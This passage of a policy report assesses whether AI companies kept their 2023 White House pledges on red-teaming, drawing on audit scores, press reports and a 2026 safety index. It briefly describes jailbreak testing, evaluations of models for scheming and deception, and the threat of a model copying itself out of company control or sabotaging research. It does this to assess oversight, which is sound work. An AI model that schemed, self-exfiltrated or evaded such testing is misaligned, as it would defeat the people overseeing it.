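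The Frontier Model Forum's later papers use the term more casually. A May 2026 brief on information sharing mentions "internal red-teaming" as a source of findings that a company might take to the government. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) describes "adversarial elicitation" by native speakers, which sounds much like red-teaming in several languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The paper uses the word "red-teaming" only for an exercise in Singapore, in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in models' answers.

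That exercise concerned societal risks, the last of the five areas in the White House pledge. OpenAI's testers in 2023 had included specialists in fairness, and DeepMind had looked for bias. The Frontier Model Forum now says its purpose is to address significant risks to public safety and national security, and its detailed definitions cover biology and cyberattacks. These definitions offer little help to companies that want a shared method for red-teaming models for discrimination.

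In November 2026 the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, similar to the one security professionals use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale considers how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. If companies adopt it, different red teams could start comparing some of their results, though a scale for jailbreaks would not cover a test like Anthropic's, which studied what the model could do with fewer safeguards.

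### Is a starting point enough?

Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, called red-teaming "strikingly vague" when described in only as much detail as in Biden's order. They objected that the order's definition left key questions unanswered, including which kinds of undesirable behaviour it covered, and in support they quoted the Forum's admission that the term lacked clarity. Their criticism was of the order, but it also applies to the Forum's definition, because the Forum adopted the order's wording eleven months later. *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also sought more precision, asking NIST to define and distinguish the different types of AI red-teaming.

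The Forum presented its 2023 definition as "a starting point" that would give researchers, governments and companies a common vocabulary. That caution was reasonable in 2023, since the four founders were calling quite different activities red-teaming. In its 2025 report on outside assessment, the Forum said it was describing current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", which did not yet exist.

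The defence is weaker for later years. The vocabulary did improve, and the December 2024 taxonomy addresses part of the objection by separating red-teaming from benchmarks and trials. But the companies had promised shared standards, and in its 2023 case study Anthropic had called red-teaming "more art than science" and wanted a repeatable process so that people could compare models fairly. Almost two years later, the Forum reported that the lack of technical standards still made outside assessors' results hard to compare. Its members could have made comparison easier by agreeing to publish the number of testers, their hours and the model version they used.

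Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may now give the task to a different organisation. They plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report in The Information relayed without independent confirmation in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 but have not said how it would enforce its rules.

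## How far have the companies kept the promise?

Most of the July signatories have published evidence of some red-teaming, but few have shown that they tested for all five kinds of risk they named. In the fullest audit, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what each had made public by 31 December 2024. By their count, only OpenAI and Anthropic fully met the red-teaming commitment, and the average score for it was 35%.

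### Three yes-or-no tests

Wang and colleagues split the first commitment into three tests and gave a company one point for each it passed. For internal red-teaming, a company had to distinguish its own staff's work from outside testing and show that its staff covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. For external red-teaming, it had to describe an organised exercise, other than a bug bounty, and what the outsiders did in it. For coverage, it had to show red-teaming in every area the pledge lists.

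When a test concerned a particular model, the researchers used the company's flagship. The table shows how the July signatories did. Its last column comes from the sixth commitment, in which the companies promised to publish the results of adversarial testing.

| Company | Flagship model | Internal | External | All risk areas | Score | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | Yes |
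| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 | No |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 | No |
| Amazon | Nova | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 | No |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | No | No | No | 0 of 3 | No |

Google did not earn the point for coverage because its red-teaming of Gemini did not extend to tool use. Meta and Amazon showed no evidence of red-teaming for tool use or self-replication, and Microsoft showed none for self-replication. Inflection said its safety team pressure-tested its models and that it had commissioned outside experts, but it gave too little detail to pass. Of the nine companies that signed later, only Nvidia passed on internal red-teaming, and none passed on coverage.

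### How reliable the scores are

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have tested its models. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones, yet it failed all three tests because it didn't describe the exercises well enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish this kind of evidence only in the sixth commitment. That is a little generous, because the companies had also agreed in the first commitment to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports. A company that tested an in-scope model thoroughly and published nothing would therefore still have broken part of its promise.

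However, the July 2023 commitment may not have covered some of the flagship models. Phi-4, for example, is a small model and was probably not covered.

Companies also had an easy way to pass the external test. Eight of the 16 passed, but Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI did so only by joining the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, the public event at DEF CON in August 2023. The other four, all July signatories, would have passed without it. Most participants at the event were not "independent domain experts", and a few days of testing at a conference do not amount to a red-teaming regime. IBM hired an outside company to red-team its Granite model but failed because it did not explain how the testing worked.

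Amazon's score may be too low. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no point for external red-teaming because they found "no relevant evidence", but elsewhere in the same table they cite Amazon's own report that it used external red-teaming on Nova. The mention might have been too brief to earn the point, but it was relevant evidence.

Anthropic's score may be too high. Wang and colleagues passed it on coverage, citing national security, chemical and biological weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication or tool use. Meta and Amazon lost the point for those same gaps. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues credit Anthropic with evaluations of autonomous replication, so the company had tested for that risk, though perhaps not by red-teaming. Reversing both scores would leave the average at 35% and OpenAI as the only company with full marks.

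The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all judgements, which also limits what can be concluded from the scores. If they had guessed yes or no at random, they would have disagreed about half the time, and the whole team later settled each disagreement together. The scores are reliable enough to support the wide gap between OpenAI and Inflection, but a difference of one point between two companies means little.

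### Did the Forum make a difference?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places in the overall ranking. On red-teaming, they earned 12 of a possible 18 points, while the other ten companies earned 5 of a possible 30.

The gap does not show that the Forum improved anyone's testing. OpenAI and Microsoft were red-teaming GPT-4 in 2022, before the Forum existed, and Amazon and Meta had been members for only about seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The members are also among the largest developers of powerful models, so they had more reason to red-team and more staff to do it and write it up. In the overall ranking, Wang and colleagues also gave companies points for membership itself, which they counted as evidence of information sharing.

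All six Forum members had also signed the commitments in July 2023, and the July group scored higher overall than the companies that signed later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July companies' business practices were a better fit for the commitments. Inflection was the only July signatory outside the Forum, and one small company is not enough to separate the effect of joining the Forum from the effect of company size.

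### What reviewers found after one year

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the pledges. She asked the seven companies that signed in July 2023 what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found that the companies had made progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less on public reporting and sharing information. Her evidence came largely from the companies' own brief answers.

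Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most of them were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate.

Meta replied that it did not test specifically for self-replication, one of the pledge's five areas, but that it did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be considered a precursor. The reply is partly convincing, since a model that copies itself to another company's server may first have to break in. But a cyberattack test doesn't cover the other steps in self-replication. Self-replication arguably matters less for Llama, whose weights anyone can download, but the pledge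 makes no exception for such models.

Grant Fergusson of the privacy group EPIC told Transformer that even when companies said they had red-teamed comprehensively, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. An unnamed whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. The promise set no minimum length for testing, so a week would not clearly have broken it.

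### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken pledge concerns Google. In late March 2025, the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most capable model, without the usual safety report (a system card or model card). The report was still missing on 9 April, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of the White House commitments and of similar promises Google had made in 2023 and 2024.

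They judged that the model was almost certainly in scope. Google would have found that hard to dispute, since it advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

Google replied that it had tested the model before release, through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". It first said this on 2 April, and a week later it had still published nothing. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined this one. Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini. Google published the model card later in April, some weeks after the launch.

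Google probably kept to the wording of the sixth commitment, because the commitment has no deadline and Google never said that it would not publish. But if it had finished its tests before the launch, as it said, it could have published at least a short account of them that day. The delay deprived the public of most of the commitment's benefit for several weeks.

The case is weaker evidence about the red-teaming itself, because nobody showed that Google had skipped it. However, Google's reply did not mention outside testers, so for those weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its promise of external red-teaming.

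Earlier that year, OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the failures "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports.

### Anthropic's web page

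Wang and colleagues had singled out Anthropic for praise for keeping a web page that listed its voluntary commitments, including those to the White House, and matched them to what it had done. In March 2025, Anthropic removed the White House pledges from its website, then said it still honoured them.

Anthropic's promise still stood after the company deleted it from its website, and the company's testing is better evidence than the deletion of whether it kept that promise. But the deletion made Anthropic harder to hold to account, because readers could no longer easily compare each pledge with the company's own description of how it had met it.

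Anthropic's current page, updated on 23 July 2026, describes much the same practice as the 2023 pledge. The company says it uses internal and external red-teaming to look for deception, jailbreaks, unexpected capabilities and misuse such as fraud, and that it publishes red-teaming results with each new family of models. Labels on the passage link it to the G7 code of conduct, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and two business pledges. The passage is general and begins with what the company "may" do, so readers still have to consult a model's system card to learn how Anthropic tested that model.

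### The record in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent comparison. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence from system cards, other public documents and a survey of the companies. The index covers four of the July signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) but not Amazon, Microsoft, Inflection or any of the nine later signatories. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed later that month, or any later models.

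All four companies had outsiders test their flagship models before public release.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Most open access | How outside findings reached the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, with the model's full reasoning visible in one set of tests | Company summary; testers may publish after company review |
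| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the UK and US government institutes, and individual red-teamers | A version without refusal training or filters | Excerpts or summaries, with OpenAI having the final say |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | A version with the relevant filters off | High-level summaries, with Google having the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | A version without refusal training or filters | Company report that summarises Apollo's findings |

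This is a fuller record than Wang and colleagues found for 2024, especially for Google and Meta. Meta now tests for "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control, so it has at least partly closed the gap it admitted two years earlier. In its cyber tests, Google gave Gemini tools to run commands and search the web, which partly provides the tool-use testing that Wang and colleagues found missing.

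The companies also published some informative results. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-team Opus 4.7. They found it strong at combining published research but weak at novel approaches, and overconfident about whether steps in a synthesis would work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no evidence that GPT-5.5 was substantially more likely than comparable models to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Meta reported that Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" with them, which lets readers compare tests of the model with tests of the finished system.

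But much of this work was capability evaluation and would not count as red-teaming under the Forum's later definitions. Handshake AI's attempts to jailbreak Muse Spark are a clear exception. When the Future of Life Institute compared the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, it concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deception and manipulation. Its comparison therefore can't show whether the companies still red-team for bias and discrimination, as they promised. One of the Institute's reviewers complained that the companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and did not explain how they chose which risks to test.

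The companies' outside testing took place before release, as the White House commitments required. But OpenAI told the Institute that its outside testers finished only after the company had begun using the model widely inside the business. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use, and Anthropic and Google did not specify. The pledge covers only public releases, so OpenAI did not break it. However, a model that can copy itself or sabotage research could do harm before any customer uses it, so outside testing that comes after internal use is too late to address part of the risk.

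The outsiders' independence also varied. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and Google pays its testers. Both companies say payment does not depend on the findings. The UK and US government institutes had no financial ties to OpenAI. Meta did not specify its ties to its testers, which included Scale AI, a company Meta had bought nearly half of in 2025. OpenAI's testers may publish freely about a model once it is public, but they need the company's approval to publish what they found before its release.

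The Institute's expert panel gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+. On the panel's scale, a C means partial assessments with little external input. The panel applied its own standards, which are stricter than the White House text. For example, it marked companies down for not having outsiders audit their internal evaluations, which the companies had never promised to do. The Institute could not independently check the companies' reports and survey answers, so it had to assume they were truthful.
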